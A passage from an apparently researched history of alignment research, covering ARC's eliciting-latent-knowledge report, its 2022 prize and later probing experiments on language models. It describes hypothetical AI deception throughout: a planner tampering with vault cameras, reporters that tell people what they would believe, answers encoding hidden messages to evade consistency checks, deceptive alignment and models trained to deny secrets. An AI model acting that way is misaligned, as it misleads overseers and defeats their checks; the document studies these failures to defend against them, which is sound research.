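Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. A few weeks later, in *AMA* (Christiano, 2021), an online Q&A, he said 50-50. The people around him were glad for him to try, but he described their consensus as "Uh, sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen". His optimism came partly from his own progress over the previous ten years, and partly from the history of mathematics and theoretical computer science, where researchers often either solve a problem or learn why they cannot. He acknowledged that those fields usually state their problems far more precisely. The closest precedent he offered was early cryptography, where people told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret before settling on formal definitions.

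Christiano also had personal reasons. He had long expected to go back to theory, and he said he would probably have left OpenAI sooner if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of its alignment team. He denied that he was returning because he had decided the existing algorithms were not ready for applied work.

### Objections and replies

Many people doubted that the worst cases would ever arise, because no real network is likely to simulate physics atom by atom or reason from a short list of axioms, as the models in Christiano's stories do. He replied that powerful models would probably do some things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling, and that a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to succeed on complicated reasoning. A larger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout.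 Christiano's argument is a good reason to test proposals on simple cases, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the failures, which a developer choosing between two imperfect methods would want to know.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but could not tell when a story should count against a proposal. Someone could defeat any proposal by saying that the designers overlooked some situation and the model learned a rule that fails in it, leading to disaster. Christiano answered that he tries to fill in the details, including which rule the model learned and why it leads to disaster, and drops the story if they contradict each other. He agreed that deciding when to stop takes discretion. Shah said that he would have trouble applying the method himself, which is a limitation because other researchers were supposed to use it.

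Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a background in cryptography, thought the comparison with cryptography should make Christiano more pessimistic, because attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Christiano suspected that theorists could usually have described those attacks in advance, and that the designers had not cared enough to prevent them. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases and found the errors were subtle.

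Yudkowsky objected that the essay made the problem sound too easy. It called egregious misalignment an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode", though both men thought strong optimisation for almost any goal would produce it by default. Christiano changed the wording. He also explained that theory accounted for only part of his optimism. He guessed that his hopes for new alignment techniques removed perhaps 25–50% of the total risk. More of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came from his belief that "winging it" could work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely.

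If improvised methods might be enough, experiments on real models could be a better use of researchers' time. Christiano accepted much of this. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He also thought people might fail at alignment through poor work at a critical moment, even if the problem was not especially hard, and considered strong applied teams the best protection against this. He wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel, and expected spending on applied work to exceed spending on theory by orders of magnitude even if theory produced a really good algorithm. Such an algorithm would be supported by convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, but not by a proof of safety, and engineers would still have to find out whether it worked.

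## The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 ARC applied its worst-case method to the single problem of how to train a model to tell people what it knows, including facts they have no way to check. The problem is known as ELK, after the title of the report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano had already written about such facts, which he called "inaccessible information", but the report tied them to one worked example, went through nine ways of training a model to reveal them, and described how each could fail. ARC announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, and named this range of approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard as the main contribution. Christiano, Cotra and Xu credited researchers at MIRI with an interest in much the same problem long before.

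### The vault

In the report's example, a vault holding a diamond has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The devices can work together in ways too complicated for the owner to follow, so she has an AI system operate them. A model called the predictor predicts the camera footage that would follow from a given sequence of actions. As in Christiano's earlier story about hijacked cameras, a planner then carries out the sequence whose predicted footage people would rate highest.

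Suppose one plan uses traps to stop the thief at the door. Another lets him leave with the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of the diamond. If both plans lead to the same footage, they get the same rating. If the screen works more reliably than the traps, the planner will choose the screen. This can happen even if the system doesn't have theft as a goal, because the planner only searches for footage that people will rate highly.

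The owner could install more cameras, or send a guard to look inside and write a report. Christiano and colleagues thought such precautions sensible but did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might fool every camera at once, or incapacitate the guard and write the report itself. They also did not want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect her diamond from her own vault.

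The predictor offers another way to find out, because it can only get the footage right if something in its computation keeps track of the screen. This is roughly what ARC meant by saying that a model "knows" something. ARC had no formal definition, but looked for a feature of the computation that reliably correlates with the fact and helps the model predict well.

They proposed adding a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", and gives an answer. The owner could reject any plan for which the answer was no, even if she didn't understand how the theft would have worked. To count as a solution, a training method must produce a reporter that never gives an answer the predictor clearly knows to be worse than another. The method must also leave the predictor about as accurate and fast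 as before and add little to the cost of training, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to use it.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened from the footage and the AI's actions. They answer questions about it, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over. Christiano and his co-authors found this plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening, and the reporter may only need to put it into words.

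To look for a way it could fail, they imagined that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Someone who observes a few of the variables can calculate the probabilities of the rest, which is called inference.

The owner's network might have just three variables, which record whether the diamond is gone, whether a fake screen is up, and whether the footage shows a diamond. Suppose that before watching, she gives the thief a 10% chance of success and, independently, gives a fake screen one chance in 10,000. The footage shows a diamond if the real one is there or if the screen is up. With these invented numbers, once she has seen a diamond in the footage,

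P(gone | footage shows a diamond) = (0.1 × 0.0001) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.00001

or about one chance in 90,000.

The predictor's network may be far larger. It could have a variable for what is at each point in space. For the plan with the screen, it may assign a 99% probability to the diamond being in the thief's bag.

A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the owner's. It finds the diamond among the points, checks whether its location counts as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country", and answers that the diamond is gone. A human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, then does the owner's calculation. It answers that the diamond is almost certainly safe, because she would believe that.

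Their answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?" differ in only one of these cases:

| What happens | Answer from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief never gets past the door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief puts up a screen, but its edge is visible | No | No | No |
| The vault puts up a perfect screen and the diamond is gone | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

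The first three cases can go into the training data, and both reporters answer them perfectly, so both have zero loss. The last case would distinguish the reporters, but people cannot label it correctly. In *ELK prize results*, ARC later described two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a hacked camera hides its theft. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both.

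If a case like the last one enters the training data with the wrong label, training will penalise the direct translator for answering correctly. The authors mostly set this problem aside because they thought developers could make such errors very rare, for instance by penalising an answer only when people are confident it is wrong and by training an AI critic to point out how people might be mistaken. They were more worried about the tie that remains when every label is correct.

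If both reporters do equally well in training, the result may well be the human simulator. It needs a copy of the owner's network and a way to do inference in it, and neither gets bigger as the predictor grows. A direct translator needs a definition of each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables, and those definitions may keep growing with the predictor. The predictor may also already contain a good model of human beings, which the simulator could reuse. Christiano and his co-authors did not rely on this possibility, because the simulator could be the simpler reporter even if it had to learn about people from scratch.

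Real neural networks are not tidy Bayesian networks, but the authors defended the simplification much as Christiano had defended his earlier simple cases. They did not claim to know which reporter gradient descent would find, and that uncertainty was enough for them to reject the method.

### Better labels

A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool people who see only the footage, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and wrongly concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer makes the same mistake, so training on these labels now favours the direct translator.

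But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels, because she can only use tricks that a person could understand. It would still fail if the planner used a trick that depends on physics nobody knows, such as an odd property of transistors that lets the planner corrupt the camera's memory.

AI assistants might teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate or amplification worked perfectly, and that people could use it to train assistants that did science quickly and described their findings honestly. The operator could then carry out and label tricks based on these discoveries.

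The counterexample to this strategy is a case where it costs too much. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which only has to fit the data, but the assistants have to reach the same knowledge in a form they can explain. The report gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might be much more expensive to train. If so, the assistants could not teach people everything the predictor knows at a cost developers would accept. A reporter could simulate the best-informed people the budget allows and still miss tricks that rely on knowledge those people lack.

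*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* then turned to imitative generalisation, which might improve people's picture of the world with as little compute as gradient descent had used to train the predictor. The operator could adopt the improved picture and use it to label even harder cases, provided that the picture still included diamonds.

### Concepts that do not match ours

As in Christiano's story about atoms, the picture of the world that best predicts the footage might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", and people who adopted it might be unable to label anything except the footage itself. Researchers call a model's basic concepts its ontology. Most of the report is about finding how a model's concepts correspond to human ones, a task the authors called "ontology identification".

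The easiest mismatch to imagine is in physics, where people might think about solid objects while the model represents atoms. Christiano and his co-authors used such cases as examples but did not consider them very likely. A model might also predict the course of a society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. Christiano and his co-authors worried most about mismatches too messy to describe as either more or less detailed than human thought. They thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. Researchers at the time could recognise some of the computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others.

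A mismatch need not be hopeless, though. Suppose the aliens who run our universe as a simulation gave us their program, a computer to run it on, and a video of ourselves walking around inside it. Discovering the program's rules unaided might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it correspond to people and chairs might take only a few. Once someone found the right correspondence, it could be obvious that it was right. But nobody can yet state a test for this that would work for any model. Without one, people can only train a reporter on cases they can label, and the human simulator fits those cases as well as an honest reporter does.

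Researchers who try to read a network directly need the same test. If a single neuron kept track of the diamond, they could find that neuron and monitor it. In the hard cases, "the diamond is in the vault" corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activations, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. A function that complicated can produce the pattern a researcher hopes to see even if nothing in the network corresponds to it. The authors concluded that interpretability and training a reporter were very nearly the same project.

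### Penalties on how the reporter works

When labels cannot separate the two reporters, a developer can look at how they arrive at their answers. The training program would then minimise

answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how much the penalty matters. Both reporters have an answer loss of zero, so training would favour whichever has the lower penalty.

A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain everything the owner believes about how the world works, whereas the translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor. But if the predictor is so large that the translator is more complex than the simulator, the penalty favours the simulator.

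The report makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Suppose the predictor models individual cells, but people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. From these counts they infer objects, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. To find that object, the direct translator has to store its exact pattern of cells. This may take about a million entries for an object with a million cells, while the human rule "it moves diagonally" is nearly as short as for a small object, so the human simulator is simpler when objects are large enough.

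The developer could penalise computation instead. The predictor has already done the hard inference, so a direct translator might just look up the result, while a human simulator has to do inference of its own. The penalty doesn't help if inference in the owner's network is fairly easy. The simulator would then need a constant amount of computation, whereas a translator working with a predictor of 10 trillion variables might have to look at a great many of them to answer one question. Harder training cases could force the simulator to do more computation, but they help only if they are still easy for the translator. An encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever set of training cases on which answering honestly would take less computation.

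A variation on this idea uses the order of the predictor's computations. Suppose a thief puts up a screen that later tears, revealing the theft. The predictor computes that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show hours later. A direct translator can answer once the first computation is done, but a human simulator has to wait for the complete predicted footage. The developer could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that went into the variables it reads, as well as for its own.

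In the report's counterexample, a very careful thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and takes the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have computed whether he will take the diamond, but it is already certain that the owner will notice nothing. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so. Such a reporter would answer "safe" before any theft had happened.

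A developer could also estimate how many predictors a reporter works with and penalise reporters that work with many, since a direct translator fits only one. If the developer rearranged the predictor's variables, the translator would produce nonsense, but a human simulator would answer as before, as long as it could still find the footage. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay about the report, compares this to playing a Japanese recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. He is making it up if he translates the recording as fluently as everything else.

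A dishonest reporter could pass this test by memorising what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it would quickly check the predictor, talk nonsense if it was the wrong one, and otherwise simulate the owner. Memorising the predictor takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, for example because it applies the same few physical laws to an enormous number of atoms. ARC acknowledged that this case was not entirely settled, because even such a predictor needs a description of how the atoms start out, including the ones that make up people.

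### Consistency checks

A human simulator tries to be convincing about one case at a time, so its answers may not fit together across cases. The report illustrates this with an action X that looks harmless but actually helps to corrupt the camera. Given X, the predictor expects tampering with a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond with a probability of 1%. The footage therefore shows a diamond about half the time. People understand nothing about X and would give tampering and a successful defence 1% each. Whenever a human simulator receives footage that shows a diamond, it considers the two explanations equally likely, and splits the 50% between them:

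| Given action X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has been corrupted | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two are unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to its answers | 0.5% | Less than 1% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although they would about 6% of the time if they were unrelated. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern, so a training program that checked many cases for such odd correlations could penalise the simulator.

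The authors hoped that checks like this would make lying take a great deal of computation. They compared the checks to a result in complexity theory about a weak judge who questions two powerful witnesses. If the witnesses cannot communicate, the judge can verify far more than with only one of them. Neither witness knows what the other has been asked, so it is very hard to keep a false story consistent. A reporter that answers questions about randomly chosen cases is in a similar position to the witnesses.

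Still, they suspected that a reporter could cheat by starting with the human simulator's answers, looking for correlations that a check might catch, and adjusting the answers to cancel them. The reporter would have to know where people's expectations are wrong, but it may not need the whole predictor for that. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the owner's network, a model only twice the size of hers might reveal enough of her mistakes, and the reporter could run it many times with less computation than one honest translation would take. Its answers could even look more consistent than the honest ones. The authors called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought that some consistency check might still work.

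The authors also thought that even penalties that fail could be of some use. In the case of the careful thief, the reporter that stops early has to contain something like a direct translator, along with a shortcut that makes it dishonest. If people could learn the two parts separately, they could discard the shortcut. The authors considered this plausible but less than 50% likely to work. They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. They described this idea only vaguely, and ARC spent the following years trying to make it precise.

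*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes what ARC would do if it were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. ARC would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. It would take a single alarm seriously even if all the other reporters disagreed, because a reporter that goes wrong will most likely say what a person would have believed. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for differing from each other.

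### What a solution would be good for

Christiano and colleagues wanted honest answers only to questions that people already understand, and only where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. They called this narrow elicitation. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 after tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. A reporter may say he chose at random, because people had no better explanation to begin with. Now suppose she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts. A reporter that says he learned the answer at school is plainly wrong, because people have a definite idea of why Bob knows the answer, even if they don't know how memory works in the brain.

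Narrow answers leave out most of the hard questions about what people ought to want, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that they might be enough. A person today can judge whether she would be fed, unharmed and fit to make decisions tomorrow, and can choose among possible tomorrows on that basis. Tomorrow she can do the same for the day after. An AI system that keeps people safe and their options open could leave the difficult judgements to the people at the end of this chain.

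The chain could still go wrong even if every link looked fine. Someone who wants more paperclips might choose an advertisement so skilfully that, five years later, a person who saw it devotes his life to making them. Narrow elicitation would not reveal this. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests comparing him with versions of himself who had seen other advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips. It acknowledges that turning this into a working method raises many complications, so its case for narrow questions depends on a second, unsolved problem.

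ARC hoped to use those answers to construct a reward that people would be happy for an AI system to maximise, a goal known as outer alignment. The report illustrated the plan with an AI that trainers reward for baking delicious cakes. The AI eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. To avoid this, the trainers would use imitative generalisation and amplification to find instructions that let people, with AI help, bake equally good cakes. The instructions might include a model of the world that nobody can read, and a solution to ELK would tell people what that model predicts about their own safety. People would use these predictions to score possible futures, then train a new AI on the scores. ARC thought that solving ELK was much of the difficulty of this plan.

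The new AI could still be deceptively aligned. ARC expected the techniques behind a solution to help with this, because the trainers would again have to favour an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss. But the simple picture of two Bayesian networks leaves out predictors that train models or search for plans while running. For such predictors, a reporter would also have to extract knowledge from the inner model. ARC had only rough ideas about how to do this, and could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining problem.

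Nate Soares of MIRI thought the approach avoided the hard part. In remarks quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he expected an AI system's abilities to jump, perhaps through something other than gradient descent, much as human knowledge grew through culture after our genes had made it possible. The system's concepts could then quickly become unintelligible to the reporter. A reporter that kept up would itself be a very powerful AI, and someone would have to keep it honest through the same jump. The report has no good answer to this. It leaves the alignment of radically new kinds of AI, which a learned system might one day design, to future people and their AI systems.

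Soares's objection is stronger against the hope that solving ELK would be enough than against the claim that people need to solve or avoid it. On the need to solve or avoid ELK, the authors wrote that optimists seemed either to expect it to be easy in practice or to think that people could manage with weaker AI systems, whose work they could still break into understandable pieces, until those systems helped find something better. The authors had spoken to nobody who expected ELK to be a real problem but did not mind leaving it unsolved.

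Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. At first, the authors thought the core of the problem was finding any loss function that preferred the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties seemed to do this in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. In April 2022, after about nine months of work, Xu wrote that a complete solution was still plausible, "maybe 1/3rd chance". He felt they had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but had not found anything like a core reason the problem could not be solved.

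## The 2022 prize and the experiments by other groups

In January and February 2022, soon after publishing the ELK report, ARC ran a contest that offered money to anyone who could find a training method that its known counterexamples did not defeat. ARC soon moved on to formal explanations of networks, while other researchers studied ELK through experiments on real language models. They mostly wanted to know how well a method worked on the models they had, whereas ARC had asked whether a method could ever fail.

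### The contest

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if a new counterexample could break it. The full $50,000 was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC also paid for good ideas it already knew, because it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

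A strategy had to handle all the counterexamples at once. It had to work when the human simulator was simpler and faster than the direct translator, when tampering looked innocent to people, and when nothing people did afterwards could expose the tampering. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

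ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* had already dealt with several earlier suggestions. In one of them, a second AI designs an experiment to show the vault's owner that something is wrong. But that AI could produce alarming evidence even when nothing was wrong, by tampering with the vault, so the owner might trust the evidence only if it took few steps to produce. Suppose it takes N steps to undo and expose 10N + 100 steps of tampering. Exposure then takes 10 steps after 200 steps of tampering, and 200 steps after 2,100. But someone could tamper slightly with an untouched vault and then expose the tampering in a total of 111 steps, so the badly corrupted vault would look safer than the normal one.

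In the first round, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* gives the number of winners as eight but lists only seven. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000. Jacob Hilton, who later ran ARC, won $10,000 and shared another $5,000. ARC would have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was on its board.

ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That sum appears to include the first $70,000, since ARC gives it as the total for the contest and five of the seven first-round winners are also among the final prizewinners.

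No prize came near $50,000, so ARC evidently thought no entry met its standard for the top award. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, which suggests that it had covered the more obvious ideas. The results are much weaker evidence about whether a solution exists, because entrants had only a few weeks and ARC decided which counterexamples were plausible.

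### What the entrants proposed

More than half of the prizewinning entries that ARC sorted by approach proposed training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, such as one that had to guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers about the thief and the diamond should help the second AI more than a human simulator's answers, which contain little beyond what people could infer from the footage. But a reporter could hide information in its wording, for example by using "The diamond is safe" and "It is safe" to tell the second AI different things. Some entrants therefore restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another.

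ARC replied that the reporter could still choose among the many stories that fit the footage, and use its choice as a code. For example, it could give any answer about what was happening on the dark side of the moon without contradicting the cameras in the vault. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that case, but many relevant details are also uncertain whenever people suspect tampering. ARC did not know whether such a code could work efficiently in general. It awarded prizes to these proposals because breaking them required the extra pessimistic assumption that it could.

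Marks proposed that training could penalise abrupt changes in answers between cases in which the predictor's activations are almost the same. For example, a thief might steal the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen takes one second to go up in his first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until it goes up between two frames and the footage shows nothing unusual. The diamond is gone each time, so honest answers hardly change. A human simulator reports the theft until the screen goes up too fast to see, then abruptly says the diamond is safe.

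But the predictor might represent the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them would barely change the predictor's activations but could completely change what it predicts has happened. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too, possibly more than a human simulator's.

Other entrants suggested a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter. For the weakest predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter. If each later predictor differs only slightly from the one before, updating an honest reporter may always be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates.

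ARC's counterexample was a predictor that learns a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might at first track moving objects and later also track individual cells, averaging the two predictions. Even if the predictor initially gives the cell-based prediction very little weight, an honest reporter immediately needs a whole new translation for the cells. Simulating a person may be easier for that part, so the reporter could be honest about some facts and dishonest about others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

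Several more approaches changed what the reporter could see or what its answers were used for:

| Approach | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the reporter for using many of the predictor's activations | A few intermediate results may reveal the truth, while a human simulator needs the footage | Sometimes fewer activations are enough to tell what people will believe |
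| Compress the predictor's state so that nobody can reconstruct the footage from it | The reporter would struggle to work out what people see | The compressor can simulate people itself and store only their beliefs |
| Change an answer by editing the predictor's state, rerun it, and check whether the new answers make sense | The edit should have realistic effects if the answer was honest | The reporter can detect the edit and describe what a person would expect to follow |
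| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons in human concepts | An honest translation would let that AI do useful work | The predictor can invent a scene with a computer in it, so that the AI runs some other calculation |

### Looking for truth without labels

In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They tried to find out what language models know without telling them any correct answers. They considered their goal similar to ELK's but treated it as an empirical problem on which they could make progress with current models.

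Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe. The probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability. For every question, the researchers feed the model both possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They first subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. If it gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, its loss on the question is

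(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, but left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%.

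Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them questions with wrong answers. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Examples with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop, and the result is not clear evidence that the model internally represented correct answers it didn't give. The researchers did not test models that were actively lying.

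A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS does not look for knowledge. Varma had shared one of the ELK prizes. Their proof takes any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, and sets p⁺ to 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, with p⁻ the opposite. The probabilities then add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. A perfect score therefore gives no reason to think that a probe has found the truth.

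The proof doesn't show which probe training finds, so they ran experiments, several on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS and two other methods that use no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many CCS probes identified the random word with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their starting weights did not.

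Next, the researchers inserted a sentence saying whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies but were mostly right about everything else. The two other methods still did well.

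A probe that reports Alice's opinion resembles a human simulator, because her beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to persist even if researchers added more consistency conditions. One proposed solution assumes that a model has only a few such features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubted this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. They also acknowledged that their probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end, instead of her beliefs.

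*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness to CCS's assumption that, once it has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The criticism shows that consistency alone cannot identify a model's representation of truth. It does not show that models lack such a representation, and the probes trained on correct answers suggest that they often have one.

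### Models trained to answer falsely

Labels for easy questions can help if a probe trained on them also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this for the research group EleutherAI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true.

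The most demanding test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training data cannot determine which one the probe will predict on Bob's questions. ARC described the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the dishonest alternative here is to repeat the model's own output.

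Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a probe trained to give Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts (0.87). CCS recovered 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the questions. This weakens the case for CCS, because the main appeal of a method without labels is that it can train on questions nobody can answer.

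Probes in a network's middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed the network's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using a rule that did not require any of Bob's questions. They argued that even an imperfect probe is useful if its mistakes differ from those of the model and of human experts.

Redwood Research's 2023 benchmarks for measurement tampering, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, address a problem closer to the vault example. As Mallen and colleagues describe them, the models learn from measurements that stand in for a real outcome. The researchers then train probes or further versions of the models only on cases where the measurements are right, and test whether these reliably predict the real outcome. Mallen and colleagues considered this less like supervising a highly capable model, because Redwood had not also trained its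 models on the true outcomes.

The quirky models are encouraging evidence that today's networks often contain a usable record of the truth even when they answer falsely. But the questions were about things people understand, such as sums and the locations of cities, and a simple linear probe could read the answers. ARC's hardest counterexamples concern models whose internal workings don't match human concepts in such a simple way. Mallen and colleagues also changed the models only slightly to teach them Bob's errors. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

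Success on most questions in 96 models does not meet ARC's worst-case standard, but ARC's counterexamples do not show that a probe would fail on any particular model.

### Getting models to reveal secrets

Later experiments used models trained to hide specific information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model, acting as an auditor, used various techniques to try to guess the secret.

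In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which often revealed the secret without looking inside the network. This is useful for auditing current models, but it works because the model can already put the secret into words. It would not help with a predictor whose knowledge has never been connected to language, or with a model that continues any opening by writing what a person would believe.

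Other researchers still try to extract knowledge from a model's internal states. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes recent methods that train a separate decoder to interpret a model's activations, much as ARC's reporter was supposed to do. Its own method trains a second personality within the model that has direct access to the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) combines several interpretability tools to find activations that carry knowledge, check that they do, and elicit the knowledge without changing the weights. *MechELK* reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. Calculating this figure requires knowing the right answers, so it cannot cover the questions ELK is ultimately about.

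*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to tell a model during training how good the oversight behind each example was. When people later use the model, they ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. In 2022 ARC had considered a similar contest proposal, which numbered evaluators from least to most careful and labelled each training example with its evaluator's number. ARC worried that the model would learn to predict how people had produced the data. If people then gave it a number higher than any real evaluator's, the model might treat that number as a labelling error.

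## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence, 2022

A direct translator and a human simulator can give the same answers for different reasons, so ARC wanted a precise account of why a computation produces its output. A formal proof would provide one, but nobody expected to prove much about a large network. Christiano, the ARC researcher Eric Neyman and Xu looked for a substitute in how mathematicians estimate quantities they cannot calculate. Their November 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, barely mentions AI outside its last appendix. It describes how a heuristic argument gives a best guess without proof, which anyone can overturn by pointing out a pattern the argument missed. They asked whether such reasoning could have rules as exact as those of proof.

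### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but a simple estimate suggests there are. Christiano and his co-authors took the estimate from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote about this kind of reasoning in 2012.

A random number between 1 and N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000,000 this is 1/13.8, or about 7%. If x is the random number, x + 2 has about the same chance. Someone who knows nothing about how the two events are related can multiply the chances, which gives about 0.0052, or 5,239 pairs below one million. This step is the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For any two quantities X and Y, the default guess for the average of their product is

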